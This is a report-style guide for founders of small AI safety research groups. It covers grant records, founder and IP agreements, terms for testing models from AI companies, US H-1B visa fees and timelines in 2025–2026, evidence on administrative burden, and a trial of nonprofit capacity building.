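A private foundation has another reason to prefer an intermediary. The IRS must approve its selection process before it can make grants to individuals for study, travel or similar purposes. A public charity does not need that approval, but it must be able to show that it chose recipients for charitable reasons and that they spent the money accordingly.

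The IRS expects a charity to record each recipient's name and address, the amount, the purpose, how the charity chose the recipient, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's insiders. A charity that sends money abroad should also check recipients against US sanctions lists, collect spending reports and be ready to stop paying. It reports foreign grants and activities above $10,000 a year on a separate schedule of its annual return.

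A young charity can neglect record-keeping without meaning to, as happened at Manifund, the funding site run by Manifold's charitable arm. According to Manifold's working notes, staff considered whether each grant served a charitable purpose before approving it but did not write down their reasoning. The notes cite a case in which the IRS refused charitable status to an organization that had kept no records of whether the students it helped were eligible. The proposed fix was to add a short written comment to every approval and require foreign grantees to track their spending.

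Manifund was also considering whether to handle money for another grantmaker. According to the notes, it is acceptable for a new nonprofit to occasionally make small mistakes on its own account, but a sponsor should meet a higher standard because clients pay it to get the legal work right. At the time, Manifund kept its money in "one big pot" and tracked each project's share in a table of transactions. That can work while the table is accurate, but the Federation of Neighborhood Centers also pooled its projects' money, and its records failed.

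### Agreements between founders

Founders often leave their own terms until last because they trust one another. In a company, a founders' agreement mainly covers shares, and usually makes each founder earn them over several years so that someone who leaves after three months does not keep a third of the business. A charity has no shares, so its founders instead have to write down who sits on the board, who can remove the executive director, how they set their own pay, and who keeps the name, website and funder relationships if they separate.

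Nonlinear says it had discussed giving its project manager 95% control of the organization she was building there, and that she wanted full control. Neither figure has a clear legal meaning in a charity, where the board has final authority and a founder can be outvoted. An agreement giving her two of three board seats from a set date would have been enforceable, provided the organization's bylaws said the same.

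A director should not vote on her own salary, so the founders need at least one board member with no financial interest in the decision. They also need a written record of the comparable salaries the board looked at. The IRS can tax an insider personally on excessive pay and penalize board members who knowingly approved it.

### Who owns the research

US law generally gives an employer the copyright in what employees write as part of their job. A contractor keeps hers unless she signs it over, even if the organization has paid her in full. This matters little for a paper that everyone wants to publish, but much more for software that the group later wants to license or sell. When Apollo Research bought its code from its nonprofit sponsor, it needed to know that the sponsor owned the code. One early contractor who had not signed over her copyright could have delayed the purchase.

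The wording of an intellectual property assignment depends on the country. In California, a contract that calls commissioned work "work made for hire" can make the organization the contractor's employer for workers' compensation, so lawyers there usually prefer a plain assignment. State law also prevents an employer from claiming most inventions that employees make in their own time with their own equipment. If a researcher is hired through an employer of record in London, that company may own the copyright at first, so its agreement with the research group has to transfer the rights. Under India's copyright law, an assignment lasts five years if it gives no duration and covers only India if it names no territory. An American template that omits both may therefore leave the group owning its Bengaluru researcher's code only in India and only for five years.

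When a researcher has a second affiliation, the organization also needs to check who owns her work. A doctoral student's university may claim what she produces with its computers or during her funded hours, and a part-time researcher's contract with her main employer may have a similar clause. A university's written consent is much easier to get before a project starts than after the resulting software has become valuable.

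### Terms with AI companies

A safety group that tests unreleased models, as FAR.AI does, needs an agreement with the company that makes them. The company will want to protect its model and plans, but the group needs to be able to publish, because a safety test that nobody outside the company can read does little for the rest of the field. Before signing, a founder should find out who decides whether a finding is confidential. A fair compromise gives the company a fixed period before publication to read a draft, ask for trade secrets to be removed and fix a dangerous flaw. If the company can withhold consent indefinitely, it can suppress an unfavorable result.

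The agreement should also state who may use the access. Contractors and people employed through an employer of record may fall outside a definition of "employees", and a company may not allow access from every country. Someone has to check the list of authorized people against the group's current staff and remove anyone who has left. If the group is part of a comprehensive sponsor, the sponsor signs, so its lawyer will need time to read the terms.

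Testing can also break a company's ordinary terms of use, which often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Written permission should cover the methods the researchers plan to use and protect their accounts from suspension. The group should keep the right to report a serious danger to a regulator, and ask whether it may share results with other safety researchers who have signed similar agreements.

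Each researcher's contract then has to include the same confidentiality duties, or the group will have promised something it cannot enforce. Those duties should cover only the company's secrets. US labor law generally lets employees discuss their pay and working conditions with one another, and a confidentiality clause that forbids this may be unlawful.

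## The H-1B fee and hiring researchers from abroad

The founder's researcher in Bengaluru can keep working from home through an employer of record. To work in California, she would need a visa, usually an H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled staff. It lasts three years, can usually be extended to six, and ties the holder to the employer that applied for it. Most employers can get one only through a lottery in March, so a founder who starts looking into it in April must wait almost a year for the next one. An employer that can prove it is a research charity can skip the lottery.

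### From job offer to first day

1. Employer registration. The Labor Department checks that the employer's tax number belongs to a real organization, which can take several days for a new one. The employer also opens an online account with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that decides the case.
2. The lottery. In March the employer enters the researcher for $215, and USCIS announces the results by the end of the month. There are 65,000 places a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US institutions. Universities, nonprofit research organizations and a few other employers are exempt from this cap and can go straight to the next step at any time of year.
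3. The wage filing. The employer promises the Labor Department that it will pay at least the going local rate for the job, and no less than it pays similar staff. The department answers within seven working days. The employer can file at most six months before the job starts.
4. The petition. The employer sends USCIS evidence that the job needs a degree in a particular field and that the researcher has one. Lottery winners have at least 90 days from April 1 to do this. USCIS can take months, but for $2,965 it will respond within 15 business days.
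5. The consular step. A researcher who lives abroad takes the approved petition to a US consulate for an interview. Someone already in the US on another visa can usually change status without leaving. The wait for an interview is hard to predict: in December 2025 the State Department began checking H-1B applicants' online presence, and consulates in India postponed many interviews by months.
6. The start date. A lottery winner can start on October 1 at the earliest. A researcher whose employer is exempt can start once she has her visa.

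A group with no legal entity cannot complete the first step because it has no tax number. A group with no payroll cannot keep the promise in the wage filing, and that promise binds the employer even when a grant installment is late or there is no work to do. A group that cannot document its research has to enter the lottery. Because a comprehensive sponsor is the legal employer, it can solve the first two problems and sometimes the third.

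The lottery has favored well-paid jobs since February 27, 2026. Each registration now gets between one and four entries, depending on the job's wage level, according to MU Visa Advisor. When DHS proposed the change in September 2025, it projected that the chance of selection would be about 15% at the lowest level and 61% at the highest. Wage levels depend on local pay for the occupation, so jobs at a safety nonprofit in the Bay Area, where AI companies set the going rate, will probably be near the lowest level. The Labor Department has also been working on new wage rules, though courts set aside a similar attempt in 2020. National Law Review suggests that employers consider making new wage filings before the new rules take effect.

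Before September 2025, employers typically paid the government $2,000 to $5,000 for an H-1B (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A research charity pays less, about $960 without faster processing. A company with up to 25 employees pays about $2,200, including the lottery fee. Legal fees add a few thousand dollars, which the employer generally has to pay.

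### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions filed after 12:01 a.m. on September 21, according to the White House (2025). The fee at first seemed to cover every new petition, but a month later USCIS explained that it applied only to people outside the United States, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy*. It did not apply to a foreign student who changed to an H-1B without leaving the country.

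If a researcher left the US while USCIS was still considering her change of status, her employer owed the $100,000 fee, according to Brown Immigration Law's *President Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Fee Proclamation Through 2027* (2025). A founder with no immigration lawyer could easily have approved a trip to a London conference without knowing it would trigger the fee.

Universities and research charities had no general exemption from this fee. An employer could ask for an exception before filing, but DHS could grant one only if it decided that hiring the person was in the national interest, that no American was available, that the person posed no threat and that charging the fee would significantly undermine US interests. Raymond reports that few employers paid the fee. Some presumably hired people already in the country, and others gave up or waited for the courts to rule.

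Courts disagreed about whether the fee was lawful. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington, DC, upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, relying on the president's broad power to restrict the entry of foreigners. The plaintiffs appealed, and the appeals court heard argument in March 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

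On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states in a separate case, as CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026) reported. He found that the payment was a tax, which only Congress can authorize, and threw out the policy implementing it. Four days later the court paused the ruling so the government could ask an appeals court for a longer stay. During the pause USCIS could again demand the fee, as the University of Michigan International Center (2026) warned its staff and students. The appeals court refused the longer stay on July 24, so USCIS could once more not collect the fee.

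Trump extended the proclamation by a year on September 18, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). Twelve days later, a federal judge in California also ruled against the fee because the agencies had skipped rulemaking procedures. AIP describes the ruling as a preliminary injunction, while Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that the judge vacated the policies. The difference could matter on appeal, but the government cannot collect the fee in either case.

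As of AIP's November 23 update, DHS had suspended the fee, so an employer filing in early December 2026 does not have to pay it. This could change. Brown Immigration Law expects the Massachusetts appeal to continue into 2027 and the government to go to the Supreme Court if it loses. A research charity that already knows whom it wants to hire from abroad has good reason to file now, since it does not have to wait for March.

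Meanwhile, DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a rule proposed on August 25, would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the cap, on top of all existing fees. The proposal and the proclamation affect nearly opposite groups of employers.

| | The 2025 proclamation | The August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Research charity hiring from abroad | Pays | Exempt |
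| Company hiring from abroad | Pays | Pays |
| Company hiring a foreign graduate already in the US | Usually exempt | Pays |
| Claimed legal basis | The president's power to restrict entry | DHS's power to charge for its services |
| Position in late November 2026 | Suspended, though extended to September 21, 2027 | Not final |

The exemption would cover universities and certain nonprofit and governmental research organizations, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee*. All other employers would pay, regardless of size. Ogletree Deakins expects the fee to apply to lottery petitions filed in 2027 if DHS finalizes the rule, but not to extensions for people who already have an H-1B.

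Paying the fee would be a considerable gamble for a small company. The proposal doesn't provide for a refund if USCIS denies the petition, and the researcher could leave for another employer a few months after arriving, as an immigration lawyer told McKenzie (2026) in *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee*. The fee for one petition would take up 17% of a first-year budget of $600,000.

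Courts may block the proposed fee too. The law lets DHS set fees that recover the full cost of its immigration services. DHS argues that this includes costs at the Labor, Justice and State departments, and it expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year. AIP calls this reading of the law novel and expects lawsuits. A founder choosing a legal form should still plan for the fee, because a court might take months to block it, as it did with the last one.

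### Proving that a group does research

A nonprofit research organization is exempt from the H-1B cap if it has tax-exempt status, normally as a 501(c)(3), and basic or applied research is one of its "fundamental" activities. Basic research is done to gain knowledge without an immediate commercial aim, and applied research is done to find a way to meet a specific need. Social science research counts, so a policy group can qualify.

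Before January 2025, a nonprofit research organization had to be "primarily engaged" in research to be exempt from the H-1B cap. A group that spent most of its budget on a fellowship and the rest on papers could have failed that test but may pass the current one. The same reform, which Berardi Immigration Law summarized when DHS proposed it, also covers people who are employed by one organization and do essential work for another. For example, a company's employee can be exempt if she spends at least half her time on qualifying work for a university.

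USCIS will look for the IRS letter granting tax-exempt status and evidence of research, such as publications, grant agreements, a budget and the duties of research staff. The founder's description of planned work in Form 1023 also matters. If she wrote mostly about workshops and raising awareness, she will have to explain how that fits with the group's claim to do research. A new group with no publications can use its grant proposal and research plan, but its case will be weaker than that of a group with two years of papers.

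The law firm Seyfarth notes that nonprofits affiliated with a university can also be exempt. They need a written agreement and an active working relationship with the university, so an occasional joint seminar is unlikely to be enough.

| Legal form | Who files | Lottery | Fee under the August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research charity with its IRS letter | The charity | No | None |
| New charity waiting for the IRS | The charity | Usually, until the letter arrives | $103,265 |
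| Comprehensive sponsorship | The sponsor | Depends on the sponsor's own research | None if the sponsor is exempt |
| Grant-based sponsorship | The project's own entity | Yes, unless that entity is itself exempt | $103,265 unless exempt |
| Public benefit corporation | The company | Usually | $103,265 |

Under comprehensive sponsorship, USCIS looks at the sponsor rather than the project. Rethink Priorities publishes its own research, so it should have a good case for exemption. A generalist sponsor with hundreds of community projects will find it harder to show that research is fundamental to what it does, even if one of those projects does only research. A founder should ask a prospective sponsor whether USCIS has ever approved an exempt H-1B petition for it.

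A project that leaves its sponsor to become a cap-exempt charity needs to do little more than file new petitions for its H-1B staff. If it becomes a company, as Apollo did, any researcher who got her H-1B through a cap-exempt employer has never been through the lottery and will generally have to enter it. The company would probably also owe the proposed fee for her. Five such researchers would cost it $516,325, and some of them might not be selected. A founder who expects to convert should find out which of her staff have already been counted against the cap before she sets a date for the conversion.

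H-1B workers who lose their job currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. In September 2026, the government proposed cutting this grace period, which would make some workers removable immediately (de Guzman, 2026, *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas*). Under this proposal, if an organization collapsed like the Federation of Neighborhood Centers, which stopped paying staff without warning, its foreign employees would have almost no time to act.

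The exemption may change. On August 24, 2026, DHS sent the White House a proposal to revise who qualifies (Espinoza Jaen, 2026). DHS had not released the text, so nobody outside the government could tell whether small research charities would still qualify.

### Other ways to hire the same person

The amounts below are approximate government fees for 2026 and leave out lawyers. The waits assume a complete application and no unusual checks.

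| Route | Who applies | Fees | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-1A (US, extraordinary ability) | A US employer or agent | $530 for a nonprofit, plus $2,965 for a fast response | 15 business days, then the consulate |
| J-1 (US, exchange visitor) | An approved exchange sponsor, often a university | About $400 | One to three months |
| Post-study work (US) | The student | About $500 | One to five months |
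| Skilled Worker (UK) | A licensed UK employer | About £2,600 for the employer and £3,900 for the researcher over three years | Up to eight weeks for the licence, then three for the visa |
| Global Talent (UK) | The researcher | About £800, plus £1,035 a year for health care | Up to eight weeks for an endorsement, then three for the visa |
| Remote work | Nobody | None | Usually a few weeks |

The O-1A is the best alternative for an established researcher. It has no lottery, and neither H-1B fee applies, so a charity and a company are in much the same position. A researcher without a major international prize has to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include original contributions to the field, scholarly articles, judging other people's work and a high salary. Someone who has well-cited papers and reviews for the main machine learning conferences has a realistic chance, but a talented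 engineer two years out of university probably does not. Collecting the evidence and reference letters can take two or three months, and a careful lawyer may charge more than for an H-1B.

A J-1 is useful if a university will host the researcher, because a new nonprofit can rarely issue the documents itself. The visa suits a visiting position better than a permanent job, and some holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B. McKenzie reports that DHS finalized a rule in summer 2026 that limits exchange visitors and foreign students to stays of up to four years.

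The easiest route for a foreign student finishing a US degree is Optional Practical Training (OPT), which allows 12 months of work in the student's field. Science and engineering graduates can get another 24 months if the employer signs a training plan and uses E-Verify, the government's system for checking the right to work. Three years would give a young company several attempts at the H-1B lottery. But DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), proposed on October 8, would charge $70,000 for the first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. At those prices, few safety groups or graduates would use it. A founder who has made an offer to someone graduating in 2027 should check the rule's status before relying on OPT.

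In the UK, an employer needs a licence to sponsor a Skilled Worker. It must have a real presence in the country, including someone there to manage the licence, so a founder cannot handle sponsorship alone from California. The job usually has to pay at least £41,700 or the going rate for the occupation, whichever is higher. Sponsorship costs much less than the six-figure H-1B fee, but a group with only one or two staff in the UK might not want to maintain a separate entity there.

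With a Global Talent visa, the researcher handles almost all of this herself. She asks an approved body, such as the Royal Society, to endorse her as a leader or potential leader in her field, and can then work for nearly anyone. Her right to stay does not depend on her employer's survival, which is particularly valuable at a young organization. The standard for endorsement is high enough to exclude many junior candidates.

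Remote work is the quickest option, and the founder is already using it. Its drawbacks are the time difference and the distance from colleagues. Remote researchers also sometimes can't use an unreleased model because the company restricts access to certain countries. The researcher in Bengaluru can keep working remotely while the founder prepares an O-1A or an exempt H-1B petition.

### The same hire, started in January or in April

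Suppose the founder decides to bring this researcher to California on an H-1B. The dates below compare a start on January 11, 2027, with one on April 12, assuming the charity already has its IRS letter, both employers pay for the faster service, and the consulate takes two months.

| Step | Charity, on time | Charity, late | Company, on time | Company, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a lawyer and registers as an employer | January 11, 2027 | April 12, 2027 | January 11, 2027 | April 12, 2027 |
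| Enters the lottery | Exempt | Exempt | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Makes the wage filing | February 1 | May 3 | Early April 2027 | Early April 2028 |
| Files the petition | February 22 | May 24 | Late April 2027 | Late April 2028 |
| Gets an answer from USCIS | March 15 | June 15 | Mid-May 2027 | Mid-May 2028 |
| Researcher gets her visa | Mid-May | Mid-August | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| First day at work | June 1, 2027 | September 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 | October 2028 |

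Starting three months late delays the charity by three months and the company by a year. Both company columns also apply only if the researcher wins the lottery, and a researcher at a low wage level is more likely to lose. The company might owe $103,265 in either year.

The charity's advantage depends on when the IRS letter arrives. If the charity applied for tax-exempt status on January 11 and the IRS took 191 days, the letter would arrive around July 21. The researcher could then start in mid-October, no sooner than if a company had hired her through the H-1B lottery. A founder who expects to hire from abroad has good reason to ask the IRS to expedite the application, or to start under a fiscal sponsor that is already tax-exempt.

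A request from USCIS for more evidence could delay any of these dates by weeks. The lawyer can prepare for that, but the founder has to supply the job description, accounts and research record, and someone has to keep track of the deadlines.

### What safety groups have reported

Very little public evidence exists on how many hires AI safety groups have lost or delayed because of visas. Rethink Priorities' 32 successful applications show that a sponsor can do this work repeatedly, but its count omits waiting times and the failures needed to calculate a success rate.

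The Labor Department publishes employers' wage filings, so anyone can look up a group such as the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. Each filing lists the job, its location and the wage offered, which helps in checking what similar groups pay. However, the employer may never follow a filing with a petition, or USCIS may deny the petition. The filing also does not record whether or when the researcher started work.

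USCIS also publishes H-1B approvals and denials by employer. The data include a sponsored project's researchers under the sponsor's name, along with its other employees. They exclude O-1A hires and candidates whom a founder never interviewed because she thought she could not afford the fee.

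## What is known about administrative load and the effect of support

Safety groups publish little about their visa cases and even less about how much research time they lose to administration. Nobody seems to have measured that time, or compared groups that got help early with groups that went without. The closest evidence comes from a few interviews in the field, surveys of American academics, and a randomized trial of small US charities.

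### What people inside the field report

In 2026 two professionals published a small interview study of how AI safety organizations find staff for operations, organization-building and research management. They approached about 20 organizations, and 12 replied. By publication they had held seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written response, so the findings rest on about seven people. All were senior staff, and most of their organizations worked on governance or on training people for the field.

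The questions were about hiring, not hours, but some answers describe who does operations work when nobody has been hired for it. Leaders of young organizations ran operations alongside the research and put off bringing in anyone from outside. Some researchers had become managers because there was no alternative. One participant said they had done so out of duty, although the job did not suit them, and were learning to manage people from courses and AI tools. Another account described operations staff with no background in operations who approached decisions as researchers would, so their organization had to correct the results and pay for more training.

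One participant raised a problem that the interviewers had not expected. They had worked at a six-year-old organization that had no record of how it had made its decisions, so they had to go through a chain of former staff to find out. The participant thought the field often lacked written processes, procedures for departing staff and ways to measure how well an organization was running. Other participants described similar consequences without naming the cause. A new operations manager at an organization without such records would spend the first months finding out what it had already promised, filed and paid for, much as EV's staff had to work out which of its two charities held which FTX money.

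Not everyone saw a shortage of staff. The leader of a small, established research organization said that hiring for operations was not among its main challenges, and that a referral had recently filled its vacancy. The interviewers think the field could still have a shortage, since an organization with good contacts may never notice one. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the jobs they filled in a year were close to operations. That is evidence of demand, but it does not show how hard the jobs were to fill.

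The interviewers acknowledge their own biases. Both were trying to move into this kind of work and had started with the idea of creating a fellowship for people like themselves. They also note that people with a hiring problem have more to say about it than people without one. They had not yet spoken to enough technical research groups, the organizations most like the hypothetical founder's. These biases and gaps are reasons to be cautious about the shortage they report. They matter less for the six-year-old organization with no records, because the participant brought that up unprompted.

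In a broader but rougher measure, an operations consultant who works with nonprofits graded 41 organizations, rating about a quarter excellent and giving 51% a C or worse. These grades probably make nonprofits look worse than they are, because the consultant also sells operations training and organizations in trouble are more likely to call a consultant.

### Fellowships and job applicants

To quantify the shortage, Kairos and Constellation projected in April 2026 that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, and that roughly seven other programs would train about 300. They extrapolated the larger figure partly from data that end in late 2024.

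The imbalance among trainees is weak evidence of a shortage. The two organizations also estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work in the field, so the ratio of trainees is about the same as the ratio of existing jobs. These programs will not correct a shortage of operations staff if there already is one, but the figures alone are not enough to establish that there is.

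The 300 trainees are also a poor measure of the supply of operations staff, because none of the seven programs specializes in operations. The programs prepare people for journalism, policy, communications, organizing student groups and founding new organizations. One of the interviewers searched four job boards for about five weeks in late summer 2025 and found 25 AI safety jobs that matched his background in operations and management. At that rate, about 250 such jobs would appear each year, nearly as many as there are trainees.

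The response to job advertisements is better evidence of a shortage. Kairos and Constellation report that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post outside research may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the main requirements. The interview participants had also found open hiring rounds disappointing, although some complained of receiving few applications at all.

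Those requirements are commitment to the mission, a good knowledge of AI safety and general competence. Most people who have run an office don't meet the first two. Kairos and Constellation think an accountant doesn't need to meet those two, so a founder hiring a bookkeeper should have many more candidates. The shortage will affect her most if she wants one person to do the accounts, run hiring rounds and manage a fellowship, and a group of four can rarely afford to hire more than one.

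Kairos and Constellation do not name the organizations behind these figures. They know the field's hiring well, having run programs in it and spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. But the same post announced their Generator Residency, a three-month program to train 15 to 30 people for these jobs, and such a program is easier to fill and fund if people believe the gap is large.

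### How much research time academics lose

The best source on hours spent on administration is the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US government agencies and research institutions that tries to reduce the paperwork attached to federal grants. It has surveyed academics three times about how much research time they lose to administration. The latest survey dates from 2018, and COGR's *Comment Letter to OSTP RFI Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025) still cites it as the most recent.

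In the first two surveys, researchers reported spending 42.3% of their research time on administrative requirements. In 2018 they reported 44.3%, or about 12 hours a week (Masucci, 2025, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*). These are percentages of the time available for research on federal projects, not of the whole working week, as the passage quoted in Good Science Project's *Reducing Bureaucracy* shows. If 12 hours is 44.3% of that time, the average researcher had about 27 hours a week for federal projects and spent 15 of them on the research itself.

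The sample is large, but only 11,167 of the 56,869 lead researchers the partnership contacted responded (20%), according to the University of Miami. Researchers who resent paperwork may have been more likely to respond, though the busiest may have skipped the survey. Respondents estimated their own time, for an organization whose purpose is to reduce the burden. The three surveys agree closely, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but a bias shared by all three would produce the same agreement.

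Grant applications took the most time. Chemistry World's *Survey finds principal investigators’ time taken up by grant writing* reported that they accounted for 15.4% of total time in the 2012 survey, more than a third of all administrative work. The rest came from many small requirements. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* cites the partnership's conclusion that no single task, or handful of tasks, explains the burden. The burden was heavier for researchers who worked with animals or human subjects, had several grants or dealt with more than one agency. Women, and researchers who were neither white nor Asian, also reported a heavier burden.

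The figure for professors could be too high or too low for the founder of a small nonprofit. A founder funded by a private foundation doesn't have to get animal research approved or write the federal reports that take up much of a professor's time. But the professor's 12 hours come on top of the work done by the university's payroll, legal, visa and grants offices, which the founder doesn't have.

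Administrative work is also spread less evenly in a small group than among professors with federal grants, who all have some of it. A founder may do nearly all the administration for three researchers, and might lose half her working week to it while they lose an hour each. An average across the four would hide this difference. Her time may also be the hardest to replace if she set the research agenda.

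Grant applications are the non-research work most likely to take a similar amount of time in both places. Apollo Research's leaders were surprised by how much of their time fundraising took, even with a sponsor handling their payroll and accounts. A founder with an administrator will probably still have to spend time on grant applications herself.

Academics in the 2012 survey estimated that better administrative support could cut the time they spent on paperwork by a quarter, according to Chemistry World. For someone with 12 hours of paperwork a week, that would save three hours. These researchers were guessing at the effect of help they did not have, and most of them already had some support from a university administration. A founder who runs her own payroll should gain more from the first few hours of help, because someone else can take over that work entirely. Epoch's "hundreds of hours"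 would be consistent with this, but it is one director's rough figure.

University administrators may also have spared researchers much extra work. Masucci cites a 172% increase between 2013 and 2023 in new or substantially changed rules for federally funded research. By 2018, about halfway through that period, researchers' own administrative time had risen by only two percentage points. One plausible explanation is that universities hired people to deal with the new rules. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports that 116 large research institutions estimated spending an average of $444,008 each in one year on a single set of rules, about disclosures for research security.

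A young safety group faces fewer rules than a university, but it has no dedicated staff to deal with a new one. When the government changed the H-1B fee four or five times in a little over a year, a university's international office could track the changes for thousands of staff, while someone at a group of four had to stop doing research to keep up with them.

### A randomized trial of support

All the evidence presented so far depends on people's impressions of how much help they need or would benefit from. Measuring the effect of help requires giving it to some organizations and not to others that are otherwise alike. The US government funded such a trial in the late 2000s. Minzner, Klerman and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Capacity-Building Programs on Nonprofits*, describe it as the first randomized evaluation of support for nonprofits' own management, which funders call capacity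 building.

The original report, *Improving Capacity among Nonprofits* (Minzner, Jastrzab and colleagues, 2010), covers 454 community and faith-based charities that had applied for help from ten larger organizations. The government had required these organizations to recruit about twice as many eligible charities as they could serve. The researchers then randomly assigned 237 charities to receive support and 217 to wait 15 months.

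Support meant training, individual advice and money. Over the 15 months, the average supported charity reported 66 hours of group training and 43 hours of individual advice, compared with 22 and 15 hours in the control group. About 78% of the supported charities also received a grant, averaging $10,712, which they could not spend on services or fundraising. They typically used the money to buy computers and financial software, improve their publicity or hire consultants.

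About half of the control group found some help elsewhere, and 13% of the charities assigned to receive support reported getting none. The comparison was therefore between more support and less, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of full support compared with none.

At the end, the researchers asked the charities more than 100 questions about how they were run. The table gives the average effect in each area in standard deviations, a measure of how much the charities differed from one another. An effect of 0.15 means that the average supported charity did better than about 56% of the control group, compared with 50% if support had made no difference.

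| Area | What it covered | Average effect | Concrete outcomes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational development | Planning, staff, technology, finances and the board | 0.15 | 8 of 37 |
| Program development | Services, clients and records of both | 0.23 | 2 of 17 |
| Revenue development | Fundraising and grants | 0.14 | 14 of 36 |
| Leadership development | Training and mentoring for leaders and boards | 0.21 | 2 of 5 |
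| Community engagement | Partnerships and publicity | 0.17 | 4 of 25 |

These effects are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 120 concrete outcomes, 30 changed significantly, when chance alone would produce about six. One of the 30 changes was for the worse, as the supported charities ended up with less money from state and local government than the control group.

The largest average effect was in program development, but it is also the least convincing. It is partly based on questions about how far a charity's thinking about a goal had progressed, from knowing that it should work on the goal to having taken steps. Supported charities progressed a lot on that scale, but only two of the 17 concrete outcomes in the area changed. Advisers had spent more than a year encouraging these charities to make plans, so the charities were likely to report having some.

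Some of the changes would be useful to any small organization. Support raised the share of charities with written job descriptions for all paid staff by about nine percentage points, and the share that regularly used financial software by a similar amount. It also helped charities look for funding. Among those that had never had federal funding, 19% of the supported group had received some by the end, compared with 8% of the control group.

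The trial found no significant effect on whether a charity prepared a budget, had an outside audit or checked that its spending was authorized. These controls matter most in the failures described earlier. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers needed a rule that stopped projects from spending money they did not have, and better software would not have supplied one. There is some sign that charities spending over $100,000 a year improved their checks on spending more than smaller ones did. This is mildly encouraging for a group with a $600,000 budget, but Minzner and colleagues tested many such differences and found no consistent pattern.

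The answers about spending checks also raise doubts about the measurements. At the start, almost nine in ten charities in both groups said they had such checks, but 15 months later only about seven in ten said so. So many charities are unlikely to have abandoned their checks in that time. More probably, some had come to understand the question differently, or another person filled in the second form.

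The charities reported all the results themselves, and the supported ones may have wanted to show that the help had worked. Supported charities were also much more likely to complete the full final survey (207 of 237, compared with 137 of 217 in the control group). The researchers gave more weight to the charities that answered to make up for the missing ones, but this works only if the missing charities resembled those that answered.

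### What the trial leaves open

The government expected better management to improve services, and better services to improve clients' lives. Minzner and colleagues tested whether support improved management, but not whether services got better or clients benefited. They did ask how many people each charity served, and support made no significant difference to that number. It made no visible difference to survival either, since eight supported charities and nine others closed during the study.

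The consultant who graded 41 nonprofits cites this trial as evidence that a well-run organization has more impact, which is more than the results show. Fifteen months may have been too short for better management to affect clients, and the researchers suggest that some benefits would appear later. Later work has followed nonprofits for longer but has not settled whether clients benefit. One study, described by NC State University, tracked more than 400 nonprofits for three years after a foundation decided on their grant applications, but it looked only at finances. The foundation also chose which applicants to fund, so the recipients may have been stronger from the start.

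The charities in the trial had little in common with an AI safety group. They were 16 years old on average, a quarter had annual revenue under $25,000, and 77% of their staff were unpaid. Many worked with children and young people, and some had no computer system for their accounts. A safety group with well-paid staff and modern software has less to gain from some of this help, and the staff hours it takes are more valuable.

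Even free help takes time, because staff have to attend the training and leaders have to act on the advice, according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. In the trial, the supported charities spent about 109 hours per organization on training and advice, some 70 more than the control group. If a founder and her researchers did the same, they would give up nearly three weeks of one person's work before doing any of the administrative work itself.

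The trial is a poor guide to the value of an operations hire, mainly because it tested whether teaching and advising people made them better at running an organization. A founder who learns to run payroll still has to do it, while hiring someone or paying a sponsor frees most of those hours. The results are more relevant to incubators and advisers that train founders. They suggest that such programs can improve an organization's habits a little, but that founders should not count on them to produce sound financial controls.

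The two approaches can cost similar amounts, though. The grants in the trial came to roughly 10% of the average charity's budget. For an organization with a $600,000 budget, that share would be $60,000, which is what a sponsor charging 10% would take and about what Epoch has offered an operations associate. Nobody has tested which of these would help a research group most for the money spent.

Such a test would be possible because some sponsors, like the program in the trial, have more qualified applicants than they can serve and could assign support at random. Rethink Priorities, which has far more applicants than places, could draw lots among the suitable ones and ask all of them to record their administrative hours and research output. A single sponsor takes on too few projects to show an effect, so several sponsors or a large funder would have to pool their results, probably for years.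 They would also need to agree on how to measure research, since the number of papers a group publishes is a poor guide to the value of those papers.

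## When to hire the first operations person

With no trial to go by, a founder has to decide by argument and rough arithmetic. The argument for hiring early has four premises:

1. Researchers' time is the scarce input. Many firms sell bookkeeping, but a group can rarely replace the person who set its research agenda.
2. Some administrative work is unavoidable. If nobody else runs the payroll, a researcher has to.
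3. Mistakes cost more to repair than to prevent.
4. Hiring takes months, so a founder who starts when she is already overwhelmed will go without help for some time.

If all four hold, she should start recruiting before there is enough administration to fill a full-time job.

Few people would dispute the second premise, but the first is doubtful for some groups. Apollo Research was short of both money and time in its first year, and a group in that position might rather hire another researcher than an operations person. The third premise holds only if the organization survives. EV suffered badly from the legal work it had put off, but a two-person project that closes after a year never has to write the policies it postponed.

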